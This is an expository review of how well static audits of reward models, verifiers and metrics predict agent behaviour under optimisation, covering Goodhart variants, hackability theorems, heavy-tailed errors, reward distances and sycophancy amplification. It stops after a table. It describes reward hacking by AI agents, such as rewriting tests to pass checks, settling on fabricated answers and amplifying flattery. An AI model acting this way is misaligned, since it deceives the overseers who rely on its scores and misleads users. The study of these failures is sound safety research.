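# Whether audits of reward models and metrics predict behaviour once agents optimise against them

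## What it means to audit a scorer and then optimise against it

A scorer is any function that assigns a score to an AI agent's output. Developers of language models use scorers to compare systems, to choose the better of two answers, and to train agents, which can learn from their scores to write higher-scoring answers. But the score is only a proxy for what the developers want. During training, an agent can raise its score in ways that do not serve the developers' goals, or that harm them, which researchers call reward hacking.

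Before training, developers usually check the scorer on a fixed set of outputs whose quality they already know. This check takes less compute than training, so if it predicted how the trained agent behaves, developers could learn that without having to train it first. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, justifies such benchmarks on these grounds. But training moves the agent towards outputs that the check may never have covered.

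### Scorers and their two uses

Most scorers are reward models, verifiers or evaluation metrics. A reward model is a neural network that developers train, usually on human judgements of which of two answers is better, to give any answer a numerical score. A verifier accepts or rejects an answer. It may be a test suite for a program, or a matcher that compares the final answer to a maths problem with the answer key. An evaluation metric is a number that developers compute from a system's outputs to report how good the system is, such as the share of benchmark questions it answers correctly.

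Any of these can be used to measure existing outputs or to shape future ones. A scorer that overrates one answer in a test set makes a single error, but an agent optimised against that scorer produces more answers of the overrated kind. A metric meant for measurement easily becomes a target, because a team that picks its next model by leaderboard score is already optimising for that score. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) treats the harms of overemphasising metrics as cases of this shift. Using a scorer also changes the data on which people later test it.

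The true reward is what the designers want. Nobody can compute it directly, so experimenters substitute a measure they trust. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), for example, uses a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The proxy reward is the score being optimised. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls a proxy misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true reward's ordering of outputs. Almost any real scorer fails that test somewhere, so the important questions are where its errors lie and whether optimisation reaches them.

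### How a score becomes behaviour

We can treat the agent as a policy, a probability distribution over outputs given an input. Optimisation starts from a base policy and makes high-scoring outputs more probable.

Best-of-N optimises against a scorer without any training. The base policy writes N answers to the same prompt, the scorer rates them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Because every candidate comes from the base policy, an answer that the policy would write once in a million tries has at most an N in a million chance of being returned.

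Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the policy itself. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect human judgements about pairs of answers and train a reward model on them. Under the usual Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two answers' scores is the log-odds that a person prefers the first to the second. Finally, the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The adjusted policy then generates the next batch. Gao and colleagues point out that best-of-N searches close to the base policy, whereas each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy produced by the previous step. Behaviour that the base policy almost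 never showed can therefore build up gradually.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the loop but replaces the reward model with a verifier. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, applied it to maths problems and to instruction-following tasks that a program can check. In each round, as *ReSyn* (2026) describes it, the policy writes several solutions to a sampled question, and each solution gets a reward of 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 otherwise. The update then makes the accepted solutions more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Because the verifier is the only check on correctness, a solution that passes by luck or trickery earns the same reward as a sound one.

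Developers commonly add a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the base policy. KL divergence measures the move: take outputs from the optimised policy and average the logarithm of how much more probable each has become since the start. It is zero while the two policies agree. Training then maximises

average proxy reward − β × KL(optimised policy ‖ base policy),

where β sets the price. The exact solution has a simple form. It multiplies the base probability of each output by exp(reward/β) and rescales, so that the probabilities sum to one; the quantity 1/β is the tilt strength. At β = 1, an output that scores 2 points above another gains on it by a factor of e², about 7.4. At β = 0.5 the factor is e⁴, about 55. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes KL regularisation as standard in most RLVR systems too.

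The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but not in which direction. Wang and colleagues note that a policy can adopt a sycophantic tone with very little increase in KL. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the penalty acted like early stopping: at a given KL distance, the true reward was the same with or without it, though they warn that this may depend on training settings. KL is also a poor measure for comparing optimisation methods, because reinforcement learning requires far more KL than best-of-N for a comparable gain. Gao and colleagues compute the KL for best-of-N as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 nats (units based on natural logarithms) at N = 16 and 5.9 at N = 1,000.

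### What a static audit reports

A static audit evaluates a scorer on a fixed set of outputs, with no agent optimising against it. For a reward model, the set usually consists of pairs of answers with the better one labelled, and the main measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that the scorer ranks in the same order as the labels. *DDO-RM* (2026), a paper on preference training, also reports the mean margin and the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The mean margin is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's, averaged over all pairs. AUC is the probability that a randomly drawn preferred answer outscores a randomly drawn rejected one, even when the two belong to different prompts. Random scores would give 0.5 on both accuracy and AUC.

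Auditors of verifiers report two error rates. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models the two separately. *TinyV* (2025) traced the false negatives of rule-based answer matchers mainly to natural language in the response or the answer key, which matchers built for bare numbers and formulas handle badly. The two errors also affect training differently, since a false negative withholds reward from good behaviour, while a false positive rewards bad behaviour and pushes the policy towards it.

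A scorer that does well in an audit can still be unsafe to train against. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that model-based verifiers for mathematical reasoning had higher static accuracy than rule-based ones but were more vulnerable to reward hacking. This is probably because every figure above is an average over the audited outputs, which weights errors by how often they occur, while optimisation favours the errors that produce the highest scores.

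### One bad answer in a thousand

Suppose that a base policy can give 1,000 different answers to a prompt, all equally likely. A scorer ranks every answer correctly except the worst, which it puts first. The answers form 499,500 pairs, and the scorer misranks only the 999 that include the worst answer, so its pairwise accuracy is 99.8%. If the better 500 answers count as correct and the rest as wrong, its AUC is 0.998. If it accepts its top 500, its false positive and false negative rates are both 0.2%.

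Best-of-N returns the worst answer whenever it turns up among the draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^N. To see what this does to quality, give the answers true values from 1 for the worst to 1,000 for the best:

| N | Chance of returning the worst answer | Average true value of the answer returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 500 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 927 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 940 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 896 |
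| 1,000 | 63% | 368 |

The selection helps a great deal up to N = 31. Beyond that, the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. By N = 1,000, the user would do better with a random answer.

A different scorer with the same accuracy leaves the worst answer in last place, splits the other 999 into 333 consecutive groups of three, orders the groups correctly and reverses the order inside each group. This misranks three pairs per group, or 999 in all. But best-of-N with this scorer never returns an answer more than two places below the best one drawn, however large N is. Pairwise accuracy therefore does not distinguish this harmless scorer from the dangerous one. A KL penalty does not either, because moving all probability onto any one of the 1,000 answers gives a KL divergence of log 1,000, about 6.9 nats, whether that answer is the best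 or the worst.

An auditor who looked at individual errors might do better, but only with a large enough sample. With the dangerous scorer, a random sample of 500 pairs contains no misranked pair 37% of the time. The example is contrived and puts the single fault in the worst possible place. How often real scorers have faults near the top of their range would have to be measured.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

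The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind this effect, all of which matter more as optimisation grows stronger.

*Regressional* Goodhart can arise from noise alone. Suppose a reward model's score equals true quality plus random error, perhaps from careless annotators. The top-scoring answer then probably has both high quality and a positive error, so its quality falls short of its score. Gao and colleagues show that if quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, each extra point of score brings Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)) points of true quality. If the noise has a quarter of the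 variance of quality, that is 0.8. In this model the agent keeps improving as its score rises, but by less than the score suggests. However, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than that of true quality, the score and true quality correlate negatively among the highest scores.

In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation takes the agent outside the region where score and quality were correlated. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were better throughout the reward model's training data, the model may learn that longer is always better, and a policy trained on it will keep writing past the point where length helps. The scorer with one bad answer in a thousand is another example, and its extreme region is that single answer. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory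 of agents that are part of their own environment, describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation scales up.

Length can also mislead in a *causal* way. If readers value only information, and informative answers tend to be long, length will correlate with quality in the audit set even though padding an answer of any length doesn't improve it.

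In *adversarial* Goodhart, an agent has a different goal from its designers, often because they rewarded the metric, and acts on the scorer to pursue that goal. For example, a coding agent may rewrite the tests meant to check its program. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for adversarial strategies and cautioned that their findings might not hold for stronger models. In 2026, Wang and colleagues listed test rewriting among the typical patterns of reward hacking in coding agents.

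A static audit is well suited to estimating ordinary noise, which shows up in ordinary outputs. It is much less able to detect other problems. Extreme outputs are mostly missing from the sample. A fixed set of answers can show that scores correlate with length, but not how deliberate padding affects them, unless the auditors add padded answers of their own. A static audit also can't detect tampering with the tests, because it doesn't include an agent that can reach them.

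### Four things an audit might predict

"Does the audit predict behaviour?" can mean several things, and a method may do well on one and fail on another.

The most basic question is whether optimisation will make behaviour worse, as judged by the true reward. Reward model benchmarks often test something weaker. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), for instance, compares how reward models rank on the benchmark with how they rank after best-of-N and reinforcement learning. A benchmark could predict that ranking perfectly even if all the resulting policies were worse than the base policy.

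An audit might also predict the direction of change, such as longer answers or more flattery. An auditor who finds that a reward model favours length can expect longer answers without knowing whether the extra length will do harm.

How soon the true reward starts to fall, measured in draws, training steps or KL divergence, depends on the starting policy as well as the scorer. In the worked example, the true reward peaks at N = 31 because the base policy gives the bad answer once in 1,000 tries. If it gave that answer once in 100,000 tries, the peak would come at about N = 316. Two developers who start from different policies could therefore audit the same reward model, get the same report, and see the true reward start to fall at very different points.

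The most demanding prediction is which particular output or trick the agent will settle on to exploit the scorer. It is also the most useful for repairs, since developers can patch a fault they can describe. Other predictions can be made without it. Gao and colleagues, for example, extrapolated how true reward changes with optimisation pressure without identifying any particular exploit. An auditor may also find a string of text that a reward model scores too highly, but not know whether training would ever come across it.

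## What theorems guarantee about the policy a scorer will produce

An audit involves no training, so using one to predict a policy's behaviour requires an argument linking the scorer's errors to that behaviour. Several research groups have turned such arguments into theorems. Most of these groups work with Markov decision processes, in which an agent observes a state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies their weight by a discount factor γ. A language model that answers one prompt and stops is the one-step case.

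The value of a policy, J(π), is the average total reward it collects, with later rewards discounted. It equals the reward for each state-action pair times the policy's discounted count of visits to that pair, summed over all pairs. Value is therefore linear in these visit counts, which matters for the first theorem.

### Proxies that never reverse an ordering

The strictest standard of safety for a proxy is that improving it never makes things worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a true reward and a proxy hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

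J_true(π) > J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′).

A proxy is unhackable if it never ranks a worse policy above a better one, as judged by the true reward, though it may rate the two equal. Two cases are uninteresting: a trivial proxy, which gives every policy the same value, and an equivalent one, which orders all policies exactly as the true reward does.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and cleaning each room has a true value of 1. A proxy that assigns 1 to the attic, 1 to the bedroom and 0 to the kitchen is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed plan. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic (true value 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (true value 2).

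If the robot tosses a coin, cleaning the attic on heads and doing nothing on tails, it earns an average of 0.5 on both the first proxy and the true reward. If it always cleans just the kitchen, it earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. So the first proxy is hackable too, once random policies are allowed.

Suppose the policy set contains an open set, which is roughly a policy together with every small variation of it. Skalse and colleagues prove that any two non-trivial reward functions that are unhackable on the whole policy set must then order its policies identically. Small changes to a policy in an open set can shift its visit counts in every direction that the environment permits. Value is linear in those counts, so each reward function has one direction of steepest increase. Unless the two directions coincide, some small shift raises one value and lowers the other. *Imperfect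 World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a second proof, which compares the gradients of the two values at each policy.

The theorem still applies if we consider only policies within some margin of the best one, because that set contains an open set. It applies to the set of nearly deterministic policies for the same reason.

For finite sets of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues show that every true reward has some non-trivial proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent. They find it by gradually changing the true reward into a reward function that reverses one of its comparisons. At some point along the way, two policies become tied before any comparison has reversed. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds the condition, missing from the original statement, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, a linear value can only increase,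 decrease or stay constant along that line, so it cannot make only some of the policies tie.

A developer who picks among five saved checkpoints is in the finite case, where the theorem guarantees that some unhackable proxy exists. This guarantee is of little practical help, because the developer would need to know the true value of all five checkpoints to tell whether a particular reward model is unhackable. Gradient training moves through a continuum of policies, and there an imperfect scorer is almost certainly hackable, so the result of an audit that checks only whether it can be hacked is known in advance.

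The size of the reversals is a better measure. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, which deals with errors in an agent's model of its environment, proposes counting a reversal only when the two policies differ by more than some ε in both the model and the true environment. The same idea works for scorers. If a scorer's error on single-turn answers never exceeds δ, two policies in a reversal cannot differ by more than δ in both true value and score, because those two differences add up to at most 2δ, the largest possible combined error on the two policies. This guarantee requires a limit on the error for every answer, but audits report averages.

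### Low average error, high regret

A scorer can have a low average error on the audited data and still produce a policy with high regret (the true reward lost by optimising the proxy). Fluri, Lang and colleagues call this an error-regret mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025). They prove that a sufficiently low expected error bounds regret, but that for any fixed error, some data distributions still allow high regret. They also prove that regularisation does not remove the problem.

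The one-step case shows why. Suppose an auditor draws answers to a prompt from a distribution D and finds an average absolute error of ε. Each answer contributes its error times its probability to that average, so the error on answer y is at most ε/D(y). Full optimisation returns the answer with the highest score. For that answer to beat the truly best one, the scorer must overrate the first, underrate the second, or both, by a total at least equal to the regret. Hence

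regret ≤ ε / (probability of the rarest answer under D).

With three possible answers, the numbers can look like this:

| Answer | Probability under the base policy | True reward | Scorer P | Scorer Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and complete | 30% | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Correct but partial | 69.9% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Fabricated | 0.1% | 0 | 1.2 | 0.1 |

On answers from the base policy, P's average error is 0.0012 and Q's is 0.1, over 80 times as large. Yet full optimisation against P always produces the fabricated answer, with the worst possible regret of 1, while full optimisation against Q produces the complete answer, with a regret of 0.

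In this example, an auditor relying on average error alone would have to show an error below 0.0001 to guarantee a regret below 0.1. If the base policy fabricated once in a million answers, the threshold would be 0.0000001. No fixed error is safe for every distribution, because a scorer can overrate a sufficiently rare bad answer as badly as P does without exceeding the permitted average. Real language models can write so many different texts that no practical audit could show an error below the threshold.

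Changing the audited distribution helps more. If the auditor gives the three answers equal weight, P's average error is 0.4 and Q's is still 0.1, which ranks the scorers correctly. So an audit should include answers that the base policy rarely writes but that optimisation could make common, and it should report which kinds of answers it barely sampled.

Regularisation keeps the policy near the base policy, where the average error means something. With a KL penalty, the best policy against P depends on the tilt strength as follows:

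| Tilt strength | Share of fabricated answers | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 2.3% | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 15% | 1.03 | 0.85 |
| 30 | 57% | 1.11 | 0.43 |
| 40 | 91% | 1.18 | 0.09 |

If optimisation makes no answer more than M times as probable as before, the average error under the new policy is at most M × ε, where ε is the average error under the original policy. At tilt strength 10, M is 23 and the limit is 0.028. Before rounding, this limit exactly equals the gap between proxy and true reward. An average error is therefore informative about the new policy once the developer also knows how much optimisation can raise the probability of any answer.

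Even at a fixed tilt strength, though, a low average error isn't enough if scores have no upper limit. If the fabricated answer becomes 1,000 times rarer and its score rises by 0.69, the higher score offsets the rarity at tilt strength 10, and the answer keeps its 2.3% share. Yet the average error under the base policy falls by a factor of more than 600. This happens because rarity lowers the measured error in proportion, while the score needed to offset it grows only logarithmically.

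### Errors with heavy tails

How high a rare answer can score depends on the tail of the error distribution. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−ax). Power laws are heavy-tailed, and the normal distribution is light-tailed.

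Their first theorem shows that a KL penalty is almost no safeguard when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed. For any target M and any ε above zero, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the base policy below ε. One such policy raises the probability of scoring above a high threshold x to c/x, where c is a constant. Those outputs then contribute at least c to the average score, while the KL divergence is roughly (c/x) × log(1/p), where p is the base policy's probability of exceeding x. With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than x, so the divergence shrinks to zero as the threshold rises.

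Suppose the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³ and c is 10. At x = 1,000, raising the policy's proxy reward by at least about 10 points takes 0.15 nats. At x = 1,000,000, the same gain takes 0.0003 nats. If the chance were e^(−x) instead, the gain would take about 10 nats at either threshold.

The new policy writes high-scoring outputs so rarely that its behaviour is almost unchanged from the base policy's. If the true reward V is light-tailed, so that the high scores come from the error, the average true reward ends up no higher than the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

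Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward V and the error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the average true reward of the best KL-penalised policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens. With penalty weight β, this policy weights each output by exp(U/β), where U = V + X is the scorer's reward. This weight is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β). Because V and X are independent, the two factors act separately, and the policy favours high V just as it would if there were no error.

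Independence is a strong assumption, and a counterexample in the same paper shows that an audit could easily miss a violation of it. In the example, true reward follows a standard normal distribution. Outputs whose true reward lies between −1 and 1 are scored with a normal error of variance 4, and all others are scored without error. The average error is zero at every level of true reward, and neither true reward nor error has a heavy tail. Yet the highest scores come almost entirely from outputs with a true reward of at most 1 and a large positive error. As the score threshold rises, the average true reward of outputs above it therefore levels off at about 1 instead of growing without limit. To catch this, an auditor would have to report the spread of the errors at each level of true reward, as well as their mean.

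To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues measured two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal, except for Starling's on random tokens, where the evidence was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. A policy that produced the best sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, which is very little for so large a divergence.

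These results make catastrophic Goodhart unlikely for the two models, but they don't show that either is safe to optimise. The measurements are of the total score, and light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors. A sample of 16,000 also gives little evidence about outputs that appear once in a million. If error were light-tailed and independent of true reward, overoptimisation would not occur, but Gao and colleagues had observed it. Kwa and colleagues think dependence between the two probably explains the discrepancy.

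Bounding the reward removes the heavy tail, and a verifier that outputs only 0 or 1 has no tail. But scorer P never scores above 1.2, and it still leads to fabrication when the penalty is weak enough. An audit of an unbounded reward model should therefore include a tail estimate, but finding a light tail rules out only the failure that occurs with almost no KL divergence.

### Proxies that correlate only under the base policy

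*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward (r > 0) on the states and actions that a base policy visits. This definition reflects how designers choose proxies. A traffic engineer, for example, may pick average speed as a proxy for short commutes because the two go together in ordinary driving. A proxy is hackable if a policy that is optimal for it earns less true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulator, autonomous cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the motorway on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

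Their main theorem bounds the true reward of any policy that visits only what the base policy can visit. Measure gains over the base policy in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Here χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average ratio of new to old probability over the new policy's visits, minus 1. The proof writes the standardised proxy as r times the standardised true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder. Under the base policy, the remainder averages zero and is uncorrelated with the true reward. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, moving to a new policy can raise the remainder's average by at most √χ², so the remainder contributes at most √(1 − r²) × √χ² to the proxy gain. Subtracting that amount from the proxy gain and dividing by r gives the theorem.

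Scorer P has a correlation of 0.98 with the true reward under the base policy. If the three answers were equally likely, the correlation would be −0.43. At tilt strength 10, the theorem guarantees that the policy's average true reward is at least 0.93, and the actual average is 0.96. The guarantee and the actual average are 0.84 and 0.85 at strength 20, and 0.42 and 0.43 at strength 30. The bound is this tight because P scores only one answer wrongly, and that answer is rare.

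However, the formula requires the exact correlation, and an auditor has only an estimate. A sample of 500 answers from the base policy has a 61% chance of containing no fabricated answers. In that case, the auditor would measure a perfect correlation, and the formula would set regularisation to zero.

Chi-squared divergence also grows much faster than KL divergence when a policy concentrates on rare outputs. For best-of-N with no tied scores, χ² is N²/(2N − 1) − 1, or about N/2, while KL grows only like log N. The damage the theorem allows therefore grows like √N. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) cites earlier work showing a lower bound of the same form, in which the regret of best-of-N for a given reward model error can grow in proportion to √N, up to logarithmic factors. As judged by the proxy, the selected answer beats the base policy in N/(N + 1) of comparisons, or 99% at N = 100, regardless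 of what happens to the true reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their approach in traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, RLHF and a small gridworld. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising it without regularisation reduced the true reward. In the insulin task, the true reward (in thousands) was −72.6 under the base policy and −599 under the unregularised policy. A KL penalty on individual actions gave −73.4, no better than the base policy, because slightly too little insulin at each step adds up to dangerous glucose levels. A χ² penalty on how often the policy visited each state and action gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward itself.

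Penalising actions and penalising visits are equivalent for single-turn chatbots, but not for agents that take many steps. In the RLHF experiment, χ² scored only slightly higher than KL (16.94 against 16.81), and the base policy scored 16.37. The comparison used the penalty strength that gave each method the highest true reward, a choice a developer could not normally make. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) extends the idea by training against a set of proxies that correlate sufficiently with the true reward.

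The theorem gives auditors a reason to report the correlation under the actual base policy, along with how far training will move the policy from that base. A correlation measured on another model's answers doesn't fit the formula. KL divergence alone can't replace the formula's χ² divergence, because a policy that makes a few very rare outputs moderately common can be close to the base policy in KL but far from it in χ².

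### Distances between reward functions

A reward distance compares two reward functions directly, without training a policy on either. Reward functions with very different values can lead to the same behaviour, so subtracting one from the other is not enough. For example, neither doubling every reward nor potential shaping changes any decision. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state. The added terms cancel over a whole trajectory, except for one that depends only on the starting state.

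*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) introduced EPIC, a distance between reward functions. EPIC converts each reward function to a standard form that shaping does not affect, then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. For single-turn answers, the standard form is the score minus the average score for that prompt.

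They prove that the regret from optimising one reward instead of the other is at most

16 × K × ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward. K is a number large enough that neither reward's optimal policy ever visits a transition more than K times as often as the coverage distribution does. It plays the same part as the multiplier M in the three-answer example. The bound can be very loose. In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, uniform coverage guarantees only that K is at most 400. With γ = 0.9, the distance then gets multiplied by up to 64,000 times the size of the reward.

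As a test, Gleave and colleagues planted an error. In a maze task they created a reward called Mirage, identical to the true one except near a remote spot that paid more than the real goal. They measured its distance from the true reward using transitions from a random policy, an expert and a mixture of the two. They did the same for rewards learned by other methods, and then trained policies on each:

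| Reward used for training | Distance, random policy | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations (state-only) | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

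For the learned rewards, the distance predicted which policies would do well, even in a second maze with the wall moved. Mirage scored better than any learned reward under two of the three coverage distributions, yet it produced the worst policy. Only the third distribution, a mixture broad enough to include the remote spot, revealed that Mirage was a poor reward.

The policy trained alongside the reward learned from demonstrations did well, with a return of −5.4, but a new policy trained from scratch on the finished reward did badly. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the reward was reasonable on the transitions the first policy took but failed on those the second one explored.

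Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object in *STARC* that EPIC's bound depends on the size of the reward function, whereas regret matters relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. Their STARC distances standardise more than EPIC does, because they also remove differences that leave the average reward for each action unchanged, and then rescale. This gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss. Whenever the proxy rates policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, the true reward lost by switching from π₁ to π₂ is at most U × distance × (best true value − worst true value), for some constant U. For some such pair of policies, the loss is at least L × distance × the same gap, for another constant L. A small STARC distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, up to those constants. EPIC has neither property when regret is measured this way.

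In 49,152 comparisons between random reward functions in small environments, EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.78, and a comparable STARC distance reached 0.86. Estimating the distance from samples was harder. In a simulated robot-arm task with continuous states, Skalse and colleagues estimated that a shaped version of the true reward was 0.90 away from it and a random reward was 1.38 away. The true distance for the shaped reward was 0. The estimates ranked the two rewards correctly, but a developer could not have used the 0.90 to certify that the shaped reward was equivalent to the true one.

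Both distances compare a proxy with the true reward, so the auditor's main difficulty is still supplying the true reward across the whole coverage distribution, including odd outputs that people have never judged. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that this is rarely possible outside benchmarks. They suggest using a reference reward trained on far more human data instead. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so a scorer's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the reference plus the reference's distance from the true reward. But the second term still has to be estimated, and if both rewards were trained on similar data, they may share the same mistakes.

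### Whether worst cases matter in ordinary training

These theorems allow for scorers whose errors fall where they do the most damage, and some also allow for any path through the space of policies. Real reward models and training runs might be much more favourable than these worst cases. Skalse and colleagues concede that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. Their definition counts a washing-up robot's reward as faulty if it gives a low score to a policy that solves climate change, though the robot would never find that policy. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise points out that hackability does not determine whether the policy that training produces is good, bad or disastrous.

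The objection is strong against unhackability but weaker against the bound for correlated proxies, which applies to every policy, including the one a developer has just trained. Given the correlation and the distance travelled, the bound is pessimistic only about where the remaining errors lie, and optimisation favours errors that raise the score. Harmful errors also occur in experiments. Skalse and colleagues cite work by Pan and colleagues, who built plausible but flawed proxies for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. The researchers picked those proxies to study the problem, so the proportion is weak evidence of how often carefully trained reward models fail.

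The theorems mostly leave out how training gets from the base policy to a better one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies reward errors by their effect on policy-gradient training, the family of methods used in RLHF. Reward hacking can result when a bad output scores higher than the truly best one. But a bad output with only a mediocre score can also hold back training if the initial policy produces it more often than the best output. A scorer can therefore rank the best output first and still lead to a poor policy, and theorems about fully optimised policies would not show this.

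The initial probabilities can also make a dangerous scorer harmless for a while. In the three-answer example, there is a 90% chance that a run of 100 answers drawn from the base policy never includes the fabricated one, and so never rewards it.

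## Predicting the direction of change from samples taken before training

The bounds above limit how much true reward a policy can lose, whatever form the scorer's errors take. A developer can also predict whether optimisation will make a particular behaviour, such as flattery, more or less common. To do this, the developer samples answers from the base policy, scores them, and labels each one for whether it shows the behaviour. This requires no training and no estimate of the true reward.

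### Reweighting the base policy

As noted earlier, the exact solution to training with a KL penalty reweights the base policy exponentially. For a single prompt, the probability of answer y becomes

π_t(y) = base(y) × exp(t × r(y)) / Z,

where t is the tilt strength, r(y) is the answer's reward, and Z is the average of exp(t × r) under the base policy.

The proof is short. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = (1/t) × [log(π_t(y)/base(y)) + log Z]. Substituting this into the objective, average reward − (1/t) × KL(π ‖ base), turns it, for any policy π, into

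(1/t) × [log Z − KL(π ‖ π_t)].

KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so π_t is the unique optimum. Any other policy π falls short of it by exactly KL(π ‖ π_t)/t, as *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) also derives. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the exponential form to control theory work from the 2000s that language model researchers largely rediscovered.

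### The covariance rule

Let g(y) measure a behaviour. It could be the length of the answer, or 1 for flattery and 0 otherwise. Its average under the optimised policy is the base policy's average of g × exp(t × r), divided by Z. Subtracting the base policy's average of g leaves

change in g = Cov(g, exp(t × r)) / Z,

with the covariance taken under the base policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this rule and apply it to sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is false.

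For a behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, the rule becomes

change in share = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Here p is the share of base-policy answers that show the behaviour, m₁ is the average exponential weight among those answers, and m₀ is the average among the rest. The behaviour becomes more common exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀. If the base policy almost always or almost never shows the behaviour, p × (1 − p) is close to zero, so moderate optimisation pressure changes its frequency little.

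When t is small, exp(t × r) is roughly 1 + t × r, so the change is roughly t × Cov(g, r). The sign of the change then depends only on which group of answers has the higher mean reward.

Suppose 10% of the base policy's answers flatter the user and score 1.0, while 90% correct the user and score 0.5. The mean comparison predicts more flattery. The exact formula multiplies the odds of flattery, initially 1 to 9, by exp(0.5 × t), so flattery rises to 15% at t = 1 and 58% at t = 5. The approximation for weak pressure gives 14.5% and 32.5%. At t = 5 it still predicts the right direction, but less than half the rise.

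### When the mean comparison gets the sign wrong

Suppose flattery still makes up 10% of the answers, but one flattering answer in a hundred scores 3 and the rest score 0. Every corrective answer still scores 0.5. The mean reward is 0.03 for flattery and 0.5 for correction, so the mean comparison predicts less flattery.

| Tilt strength | Flattery when every flattering answer scores 1.0 | Flattery when 1% of flattering answers score 3 and the rest 0 |
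|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 15% | 7.4% |
| 2 | 23% | 17% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 5 | 58% | 99.7% |

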